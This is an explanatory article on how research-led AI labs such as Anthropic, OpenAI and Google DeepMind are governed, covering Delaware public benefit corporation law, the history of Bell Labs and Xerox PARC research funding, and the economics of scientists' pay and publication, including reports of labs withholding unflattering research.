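# Research-led AI labs: how they are governed and whether research holds out against profit

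## What a research-led AI lab is

A research-led AI lab is an AI developer that is led mainly by scientists and says research goals set its direction. Two examples are Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, trained as a neuroscientist, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a physicist. Both men have spoken at Davos in favor of companies led by researchers. Several research-led labs tell investors and the public that a mission comes before profit. To keep that promise, a lab needs research primacy, the rule or practice that research goals, including those of safety research, take priority over revenue when the two conflict.

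Money makes the rule hard to keep. In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto trained the best image-recognition network of its day on two graphics cards. By October 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November the company sold shares to the public for the first time, 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $93.5 billion, and nearly all of it went to the company rather than to earlier shareholders who were selling. What keeps research first when a lab run by scientists needs this much money?

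A lab whose revenue is growing quickly may still depend on its investors. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year before, but its computing commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to burn billions in its first years on the stock market. Both can be right if most of the computing bill is still to come, in which case the company will need its investors to be patient for some time.

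### Academic roots

Scientists who run AI companies often point to their academic roots. The phrase can refer to at least three things, and a lab can have any one of them without the others: the founders' university training, the lab's origin in a university group, and the firm's use of academic norms, especially open publication.

Safe Superintelligence was founded by a trained researcher but is not open about its work. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, took a doctorate at Toronto, belonged to the three-person team of 2012 and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, the company's research is highly confidential, and the chipmaker Nvidia got a rare look at it in connection with its investment. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is more open, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has a master's degree in engineering and made his career in quantitative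 finance. The company gives away the weights of its models (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run the models) and publishes papers on how it built them.

Zhipu, in Beijing, came out of a university group at Tsinghua. It is a listed company, with a market value of $95 billion in June 2026 according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). OpenAI never belonged to a university, but it began with an academic purpose. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* (Ebrahim) describes a non-profit scientific laboratory that set out in 2015 to make its findings public and free of royalties. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding the design and training details of its main model, GPT-4. Norms of open publication are probably the easiest of the three to lose, because managers can drop them without changing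 the founders or the company's history.

The table lists the main AI developers, not all of which meet the definition of a research-led lab. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is an entrepreneur, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is an investor, and Meta's research group answers to executives who are not scientists. The table includes these three companies because they hire from the same pool of researchers as the research-led labs and face the same costs.

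| Lab | Founded | Founders' background | First funder | Legal form, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | A neuroscientist, a machine-learning researcher and an entrepreneur | Venture investors | Unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent |
| FAIR | 2013 | Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University | Facebook, now Meta | Research group inside Meta, a listed company |
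| Ai2 | 2014 | Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, with a computer science professor as first head | Paul Allen | Non-profit institute |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Researchers, engineers and technology investors | Donors, Musk among them | Unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation under a non-profit |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Computer scientists from Tsinghua University | Chinese venture investors | Chinese company listed in Hong Kong |
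| Anthropic | 2021 | Seven former OpenAI staff, most of them researchers | Private investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer | Delaware public benefit corporation listed on Nasdaq |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk, with researchers from other AI labs | Musk | Division of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang, an engineer and hedge fund founder | High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund | Private Chinese company |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever, with a second researcher and an investor | Venture investors | Private American company |

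Four of the nine labs started with money from donors or their own founder. By the end of 2026, only Ai2 had neither outside shareholders nor a corporate parent. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan from outsiders and Liang. Liang personally put in some 20 billion of that, which, in Jiang's account, let him keep control of the company's direction. A second round in October brought in nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful Chinese state-backed institutions among the investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), without releasing a product.

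### Who controls a company

A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so whoever holds most of the votes can eventually replace the people in charge.

Directors owe a legal duty to the company and its shareholders. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, wherever they operate, and directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. In practice directors have considerable discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision made with care and without a conflict of interest.

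A share usually combines a claim on profits with a vote, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes how Anthropic does this. Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to the company's business partners, carry the same claim on profits but almost no voting rights. A single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a company they own, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Another class allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, to elect a majority of the board.

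A non-profit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and typically only they and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce that duty, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out. A non-profit can still control a business by owning its shares or by holding the right to choose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes every member of the business's board, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

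A stock market listing lets anyone buy a company's shares. The company gets access to far more capital, but it must publish its accounts every quarter, and its managers face a share price that changes every trading day. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Under Nasdaq's rules it is a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some requirements on independent directors.

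OpenAI has not gone public. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as the reason, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). By December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI had cut the private funding it sought from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Weak investor demand may also have contributed to the delay.

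### The Delaware public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Delaware's PBC law took effect on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's online legal casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. The law is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

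To become a public benefit corporation, a company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It can be of many kinds, such as artistic, religious, scientific or technological. Anthropic's certificate commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

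The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial return, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute sets no weights or order of priority, so a board that gave returns the most weight in nearly every decision could still claim to be balancing all three.

It would also be hard to prove that the board had breached its duty to balance. The Delaware Code treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict of interest. Without such a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. This affects damages, because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying them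 for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or jointly with other plaintiffs, can sue over the balance. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic's private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so before the listing a plaintiff would have needed about $19 billion of stock. Now $2 million is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. OpenAI is still under the 2% rule, which would require $25 billion of stock at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in late 2026. Its Foundation and Microsoft, whose stake Ebrahim puts at 27%, both meet that threshold, but very few others can. A low threshold does not necessarily favor the mission, because a fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can also buy $2 million of stock and sue.

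People outside the company have no claim, because the statute expressly relieves directors of any duty to a person based on that person's interest in the public benefit. Even if the company names humanity as the beneficiary, no one can sue merely as a member of humanity.

The reporting rules are light as well. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of the public benefit objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, the facts relevant to those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the statement or meet an outside auditor's standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

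For most decisions, the PBC form changes little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars consider PBCs nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of an ordinary corporation who take the public into account. The important exception is the sale of a company. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors of an ordinary corporation that is being sold must seek the highest price reasonably available. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The directors would have breached their duty by refusing so high an offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum.

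A Delaware court ruled on July 29, 2026 that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders, whose share of the common stock could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not done enough to find a better price. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that a duty to get the highest price is inconsistent with the directors' duty to balance competing interests.

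The ruling gives an AI lab's board strong legal support for turning down a rich buyer it distrusts. It is weaker evidence that a court would force a board to honor its mission. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and did not challenge how it had weighed the public benefit, so the judge did not need to examine that balance. Greco and Guarnera note that the court also left open whether a stricter test might apply to the sale of a PBC. The protection the court did apply covers any informed and disinterested decision, including a decision to sell to the highest bidder and abandon the mission.

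The law permits a company to adopt a mission but doesn't enforce it. Directors decide how much weight to give the mission and profit, and courts defer to them. Only shareholders can object, and as a group they have the most to gain from profit. A charity, by contrast, must answer to the attorney general. The statute also requires no special vote to give up the status. Unless its own rules are stricter, a company can do so through the ordinary procedure for amending its certificate, which requires approval by the board and a majority of the voting shares.

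### Four levers

The law leaves the decision to directors, so the outcome of a conflict between research and revenue depends on what influences them. Four influences matter most. One is funding, because a funder can attach conditions or decline to provide more money. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that, according to Ebrahim, would have turned the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure.

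Some labs have given mission guardians part of the power to elect the board. These guardians are people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission. Anthropic's trustees and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation both have that role.

Employment terms determine what scientists may publish, what they earn and what they lose if they leave or object. These terms can also conflict with the lab's mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but then gave employees and big technology partners large stakes in future profits, and that these "superstakeholders" now push the companies toward profit.

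The last lever is the power to stop a release. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the non-profit can halt the release. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in it that such a decision go to the board.

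## How industrial laboratories funded open-ended research before AI

Large American companies began paying for open-ended science in the 1920s. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that the country's universities were then behind the world frontier. A company that needed new physics or chemistry therefore had to produce some of it itself. The expense was hard to justify financially. The management scholar Henry Chesbrough points out in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that a company cannot specify in advance what its research will produce, and some of the results will be more useful to other firms. Whoever pays has to wait for years and share the gains. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, could afford to do both for about half a century.

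### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

AT&T set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925 and owned it jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. AT&T's local operating companies sold telephone service and bought their equipment from Western Electric, which built what Bell Labs designed. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) puts AT&T's share of the country's long-distance facilities in 1956 at 98%, and Western Electric's share of telephone equipment at more than 90%. Bell Labs had 6,000 staff in 1950. A third were scientists and engineers, about 1% of all the scientists and engineers working in the United States.

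Nobody knew which branch of science would help with telephones, so the first head of research at Bell Labs included fields from magnetism and optics to psychology and meteorology. Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948 and the solar cell in 1954.

State regulators set a telephone monopoly's rates to cover the expenses they considered reasonable, plus a fair return on the capital invested. If regulators accepted research as an expense, callers paid for it, and shareholders earned their return whether or not the research led to anything.

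AT&T charged its local telephone companies for research through a "license contract", which the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) traces to 1918. AT&T promised advice, assistance and continuous fundamental research, and each local company paid it 1% of revenue. The research budget could therefore grow with the telephone business without anyone having to justify it by naming a product. From October 1974, the companies instead paid AT&T's actual costs plus a return on its capital. The yearly payment from Pacific Telephone, the local company in California, rose from $12.2 million in 1965 to $69.4 million in 1977, when it was still only 2.08% of Pacific's operating expenses. About 40% of license contract spending went to Bell Labs, so research made up less than 1% of those expenses.

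After examining these charges for two years, the commission's accountants concluded that $153.9 million of the $218.0 million a year that Bell Labs billed for research was product development, which Western Electric should pay for. Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, testified that much of the work would probably stop if the telephone companies no longer funded it. A manufacturer could not be expected to support research that broad, and no single telephone company could afford it.

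The commission judged the research about as useful for designing products to sell against competitors as for improving the network, so it let Pacific charge its customers for only half the cost. It had no power to stop Pacific from paying AT&T in full, but the other half had to come out of Pacific's profits. Since AT&T owned about 90% of Pacific's stock, AT&T was now paying for much of that research itself.

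### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T over its monopoly, seeking to separate Western Electric from the company. It alleged that AT&T shut rivals out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep AT&T whole. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree.

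The decree left AT&T intact but imposed two main conditions. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it, and to license later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications. The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Of the patents covered, 58% had their main use outside telecommunications.

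To measure the effect of the free licenses, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. An inventor must cite the earlier patents an invention builds on, even when using them costs nothing. They could match 4,533 Bell patents to 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations by 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more citations in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

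Between those years, other companies cited a Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. Most of the increase came from small, young firms and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%. Citations from everyone else rose by an estimated 6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A general boom in electronics could have produced the same rise in citations, so the economists looked at General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which the decree excluded, and at ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. Those four did not cite Bell's patents any more than before, which is good evidence that the free licenses caused the rise. The evidence that the additional inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion is much weaker, because that estimate assumes none of them would have existed without a free license.

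In telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, they found no increase. Competitors could now use Bell's patents but had almost nobody to sell to, because the local telephone companies bought from Western Electric. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

The decree therefore did AT&T little harm. Most of the benefit went to firms in industries that AT&T could not legally enter, and those firms took no telephone customers from it. AT&T's reported research and development spending stayed at about 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960. Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, although its work shifted toward telecommunications.

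Bell's reputation for openness owes a good deal to this court order. Its scientists did publish their basic research, but before the order a patent license typically cost between 1% and 6% of the net sales price. In 1934 federal investigators found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of the inventions.

### The break-up and after

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and this time it won a break-up. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up 22 local telephone companies with assets of about $115 billion, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*. AT&T kept long-distance service, manufacturing and Bell Labs, with assets of $34 billion, but it could no longer bill the local companies each year for research.

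In return, AT&T gained more control over its inventions. Communications News's *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983) noted that regulation and the 1956 decree had prevented the Bell System from fully exploiting many of them. AT&T could now try to profit from its science in other industries, but it had lost the customers who used to pay for that science regardless of the results.

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent. Lucent merged with the French manufacturer Alcatel in 2006. The combined company withdrew from basic physics research in 2008, and Nokia bought it in 2016. Tanenbaum had warned of roughly this outcome if research depended on a manufacturer. The break-up was probably not the only cause, since Lucent also suffered badly when telecommunications spending collapsed in the early 2000s.

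### Xerox PARC

Xerox, which had grown rich on photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Within a few years, researchers there had built a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and Ethernet, a network for connecting such computers. The research was highly successful, but other companies made most of the money from personal computers.

One explanation is that Xerox's top managers, as strategy+business describes them, were preoccupied with defending the copier business against Japanese competitors. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, find a deeper cause in Xerox's earlier success. The company had made its fortune by finding a profitable way to sell a copying technology that other leading firms had turned down. Its managers learned from that experience what a good business looked like, and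 they later judged PARC's inventions by the same standard. Xerox did build a business on PARC's laser printer, which had much in common with a copier, but the personal computer needed different customers and a different way of making money.

Between 1979 and 1998, thirty-five technology organizations emerged from Xerox's research centers, and *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* describes how the company managed them. At first it left them largely alone. Later it made case-by-case arrangements, then set up an internal venture capital fund, and finally kept only the projects that fitted its strategy. Xerox withdrew in an orderly way from fields it considered marginal, but lost whatever it might have earned there. To earn that money, Xerox would have had to want to enter the businesses its scientists had made possible, as well as manage the spin-offs better.

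### Why companies cut research

Two famous laboratories are too small a sample to show what companies in general were doing. In 2018 Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi reported that scientific publications by company researchers had declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. They thought changed publishing habits were unlikely to be the main reason. By 2018 American businesses were spending $337 billion a year on research and development, but only one-fifth of it on research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

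Arora and Belenzon then looked for the cause with Lia Sheer. *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2019) describes their data, which cover 800,000 scientific publications by 4,090 American firms between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cite them. If a company's own patent cites its paper, the company has probably used the science, and if a rival's patent cites it, the knowledge has spilled over.

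Firms published more when their own inventors used the research and less when rivals did. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) found that citations by firms' own inventors and by rivals both became more common over the period, but that citations by rivals rose faster. In the published version (2021), they conclude that firms are likely to reduce the share of research in their budgets as they become more sensitive to rivals using it. This is a plausible explanation for the overall decline, though the economists say only that the two may be related.

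Universities are another explanation. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that inventions from universities and public institutes substitute for corporate ones and reduce companies' demand for their own research. This fits the history, since companies started their laboratories when universities were weak. Both explanations can be true, since a firm may gain less from its own research because universities offer a substitute, and lose more from it because rivals read its papers.

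A simple inequality describes the decision. A company keeps a research laboratory open as long as

**G + T > C + L**

where G is the yearly profit it expects from using the research itself, T is the shortfall its owner will tolerate, C is the cost of the laboratory, and L is the profit it loses because rivals use the results. Arora and colleagues study the balance between G and L. T is needed to account for owners with money to spare or a reason other than profit. Gains to outsiders count in L only if they hurt the company. When another firm sold transistors for hearing aids, AT&T lost nothing.

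A hypothetical laboratory costs its parent company $100 million a year and earns it $80 million, while rivals' use of the laboratory's papers costs the parent another $10 million. The parent tolerates a shortfall of up to $40 million, so it keeps the laboratory open at a shortfall of $30 million. If rivals learn to apply the papers faster and the loss from their use rises to $35 million, the shortfall grows to $55 million and the parent cuts the research, even though it is as good as before.

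The company could also keep the laboratory open but stop publishing. If that reduces the loss to $15 million, the research is again worth funding by the owner's standard (120 > 115). The scientists keep their jobs, but the public can no longer read their results. A count of publications would fall by the same amount whether the company closed the laboratory or stopped publishing.

Before 1984, AT&T's telephone customers covered much of the cost of its research, and its monopoly meant that it lost almost nothing to competitors. Xerox gained too little from its computer research because it made so little use of it. Today, Google and Meta can tolerate a high net cost for their laboratories, DeepMind and FAIR, because of their advertising profits.

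### How commercial the laboratories were

Perhaps owners never tolerated much open-ended research. Most of the staff at Bell Labs did something other than the curiosity-driven physics for which it is remembered. Kenneth McKay, an executive vice president of the Labs, told the California commission that about 45% of the total effort went to developing and designing specific products, which Western Electric paid for. Basic research took about a quarter of the money that came through the license contract. On those figures, it cannot have been much more than one-seventh of the Labs' work.

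Some of what AT&T billed as research was commercial too. One project, *Engineering Studies of Business Communications Systems*, cost about $3.5 million a year in 1975 and 1976, and AT&T charged all of it to the license contract. In the project's file, the commission found mainly work on standards and features for Western Electric's office switchboards, along with models for pricing them. Pacific resisted handing over six other project files, and the commission counted this against it. The accountants also found pairs of projects with nearly identical titles, one billed as fundamental development and the other as product design, and people from the same departments worked on both.

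The commission did not accept that everything at the Labs was product development, and it agreed with McKay that the first transistor was a laboratory device with no commercial use at the time. The evidence comes from the mid-1970s, when AT&T was responding to new competition in office equipment, so the balance may have been different in the 1940s. Even a quarter of the license money was a large sum for basic research, roughly $55 million a year.

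Bell Labs did support open-ended research, though its scientists had less freedom than legend suggests. The product work around that research may have helped it survive. Western Electric built nearly all of the country's telephone equipment, so there was a good chance it could use a discovery made at Bell Labs. Xerox, which sold copiers, was less likely to have a use for the work of PARC's computer scientists.

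## Pay, publication and hiring: how companies employ academic scientists

A company can offer a university scientist money, as salary and shares, and the freedom to choose some research problems and publish the results. Scientists want to publish because any future employer can see published work, while a scientist whose work stays secret must rely on the current employer to vouch for it. The company has reason to object because rivals read the papers. In the inequality G + T > C + L, open publication raises L, the profit lost to rivals, but it also lowers C, the cost of the laboratory, if scientists will work for less pay in return.

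### The price of publishing

Ordinary salary data cannot show whether they do, because the best scientists tend to get both the highest pay and the most freedom. Scott Stern, an economist now at MIT, found a way around this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists who were leaving postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate, and compared the different job offers each person had received. In simplified form, the model is

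**ln(w) = a − d × P**

where w is the salary in an offer, a stands for everything about the person that raises or lowers all of that person's offers, P is 1 if the company allows publication and 0 if it does not, and d measures the discount. Two offers to the same person share the same a, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the effect of publishing.

Suppose one biologist can choose between $100,000 at a secretive company and $75,000 at an open one, and a more sought-after biologist can choose between $160,000 and $120,000 at the same two companies. Each would have to give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. If the first takes the secretive job and the second takes the open one, a salary survey will show the open company paying $20,000 more.

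Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist and found that companies that let scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less pay. He found no such gap when he compared offers made to different people. The sample was small, and the companies that allowed publishing may also have offered better colleagues or equipment, which would explain part of the difference.

Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, dealt with the second problem by using hypothetical jobs. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they cared more about it. A secretive company can therefore avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but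 it will probably get weaker scientists.

For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) ran a larger survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would not give it up for almost any amount. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who came from top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing, but they also wanted higher pay from companies that allowed it. A lab that wants the strongest researchers may have to offer both freedom to publish and high pay.

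Scientists also sort themselves between industry and academia before any company makes an offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic science, and more about salary and resources, than those who preferred a university career. Some scientists and engineers also seem to accept lower pay for the freedom to choose problems. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates at start-ups earn about 20% less than their peers at established firms and put a high value on autonomy and on working with the newest technology.

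None of this research looked specifically at AI labs, and people may not act as they say they would in surveys about hypothetical jobs. The research also doesn't establish how long a pay discount lasts. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who publishes mainly to impress future employers may accept lower pay at first, then ask for more or leave once the papers are out. A company can count on a lasting discount only from scientists who value open science for its own sake.

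### The move out of universities

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the movement of AI researchers into companies in a 2023 article in *Science*. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. In its summary of the article, MIT Sloan describes industry as taking the lead in basic AI research that universities had traditionally done.

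*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows the careers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by matching their papers to Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold for academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $294,000 to $1.55 million, and it is probably wider now because the pay data end before ChatGPT's release.

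Researchers who permanently left universities published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who moved from one academic job to another. Leaving may not have caused all of the drop in papers, since researchers who have lost interest in publishing have less reason to stay at a university.

Company researchers were publishing less, relative to academics, well before the labs became openly secretive. Industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period. Those shares imply that the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic at the start, and about 22% as many by 2019. Companies may already have been tightening their rules on publishing, but they were also hiring more people to build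 products, who would have had less to publish under any rules.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, finds that the researchers most likely to move to companies are young, highly cited and from leading institutions, and that their work tends to be less novel and have less impact after they move. One explanation, from Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, is that dominant companies sometimes hire leading researchers to keep them away from rivals, without having much use for their work. The International Center for Law & Economics is somewhat skeptical of that argument, citing Ronald Coase's remark that economists tend to look for a monopoly behind any business practice they do not understand.

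A joint appointment can let researchers split their week between a university and a company, keeping some academic freedom while earning industry pay. Professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether such posts were becoming rarer. One at New York University thought they were, because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time work.

Paper counts are weak evidence of any single lab's publication policy. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts AI preprints, papers that researchers post before formal review, by type of institution, not by individual lab. Even a count by lab would not show a change in what the papers contain, since a company could publish as many papers as before but leave out the ones that explain how its main product works.

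### Openness as a hiring tool

Open publication helped companies recruit from universities in the 2010s, and OpenAI made it part of its founding promise. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help start OpenAI, said he had turned down offers of several times what OpenAI paid him. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. His case fits both parts of the research on publishing, since he accepted much lower pay to work at an open, non-profit laboratory but was still very highly paid.

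Whether a company gains from letting its scientists publish depends on how much revenue it has to lose. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers who each accept $100,000 a year less in exchange for the right to publish, which saves it $50 million a year. Suppose also that the papers help rivals take sales worth 1% of the lab's revenue and, for simplicity, that all of this is lost profit. With $1 billion in revenue, the lab loses $10 million and should keep publishing. With $10 billion, it loses $100 million, twice what it saves. The scientists value publishing as much as before, but the company now does better by paying them more and keeping their work secret.

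OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test results but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. Academic researchers could use the model but could not reproduce it or examine how OpenAI had built it.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design on which GPT-4 and nearly all other large language models rely, so the company had more reason than most to regret its openness. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much stricter about publishing research. The account came from seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade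 several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

A delay limited to strategic papers roughly fits the arithmetic above, since a lab can keep much of its appeal to scientists by publishing whatever rivals cannot easily sell. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has served more than two million researchers in 190 countries and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. But the same scientists said DeepMind had also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research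 for competitive advantage*. A paper that reports a poor test score gives a rival little to copy, but holding it back protects the company's reputation.

### Findings that embarrass the company

Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, left in September 2025, reportedly frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member had also left. WIRED's sources said the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as those about jobs AI might replace.

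The reporting line makes the complaint somewhat more credible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the team answered to OpenAI's chief economist, who answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had already left in 2024, saying that the limits on publishing had "become too much". His explanation was milder than Cunningham's. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work, that it was hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him.

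In spring 2026 the New York Times reported that Lehane had stopped or sidelined several research projects. Saunders's *AI Politics 13* lists them: AI's environmental effects, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. The sources were anonymous, but Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics", and did not deny that some kinds of research had lost priority.

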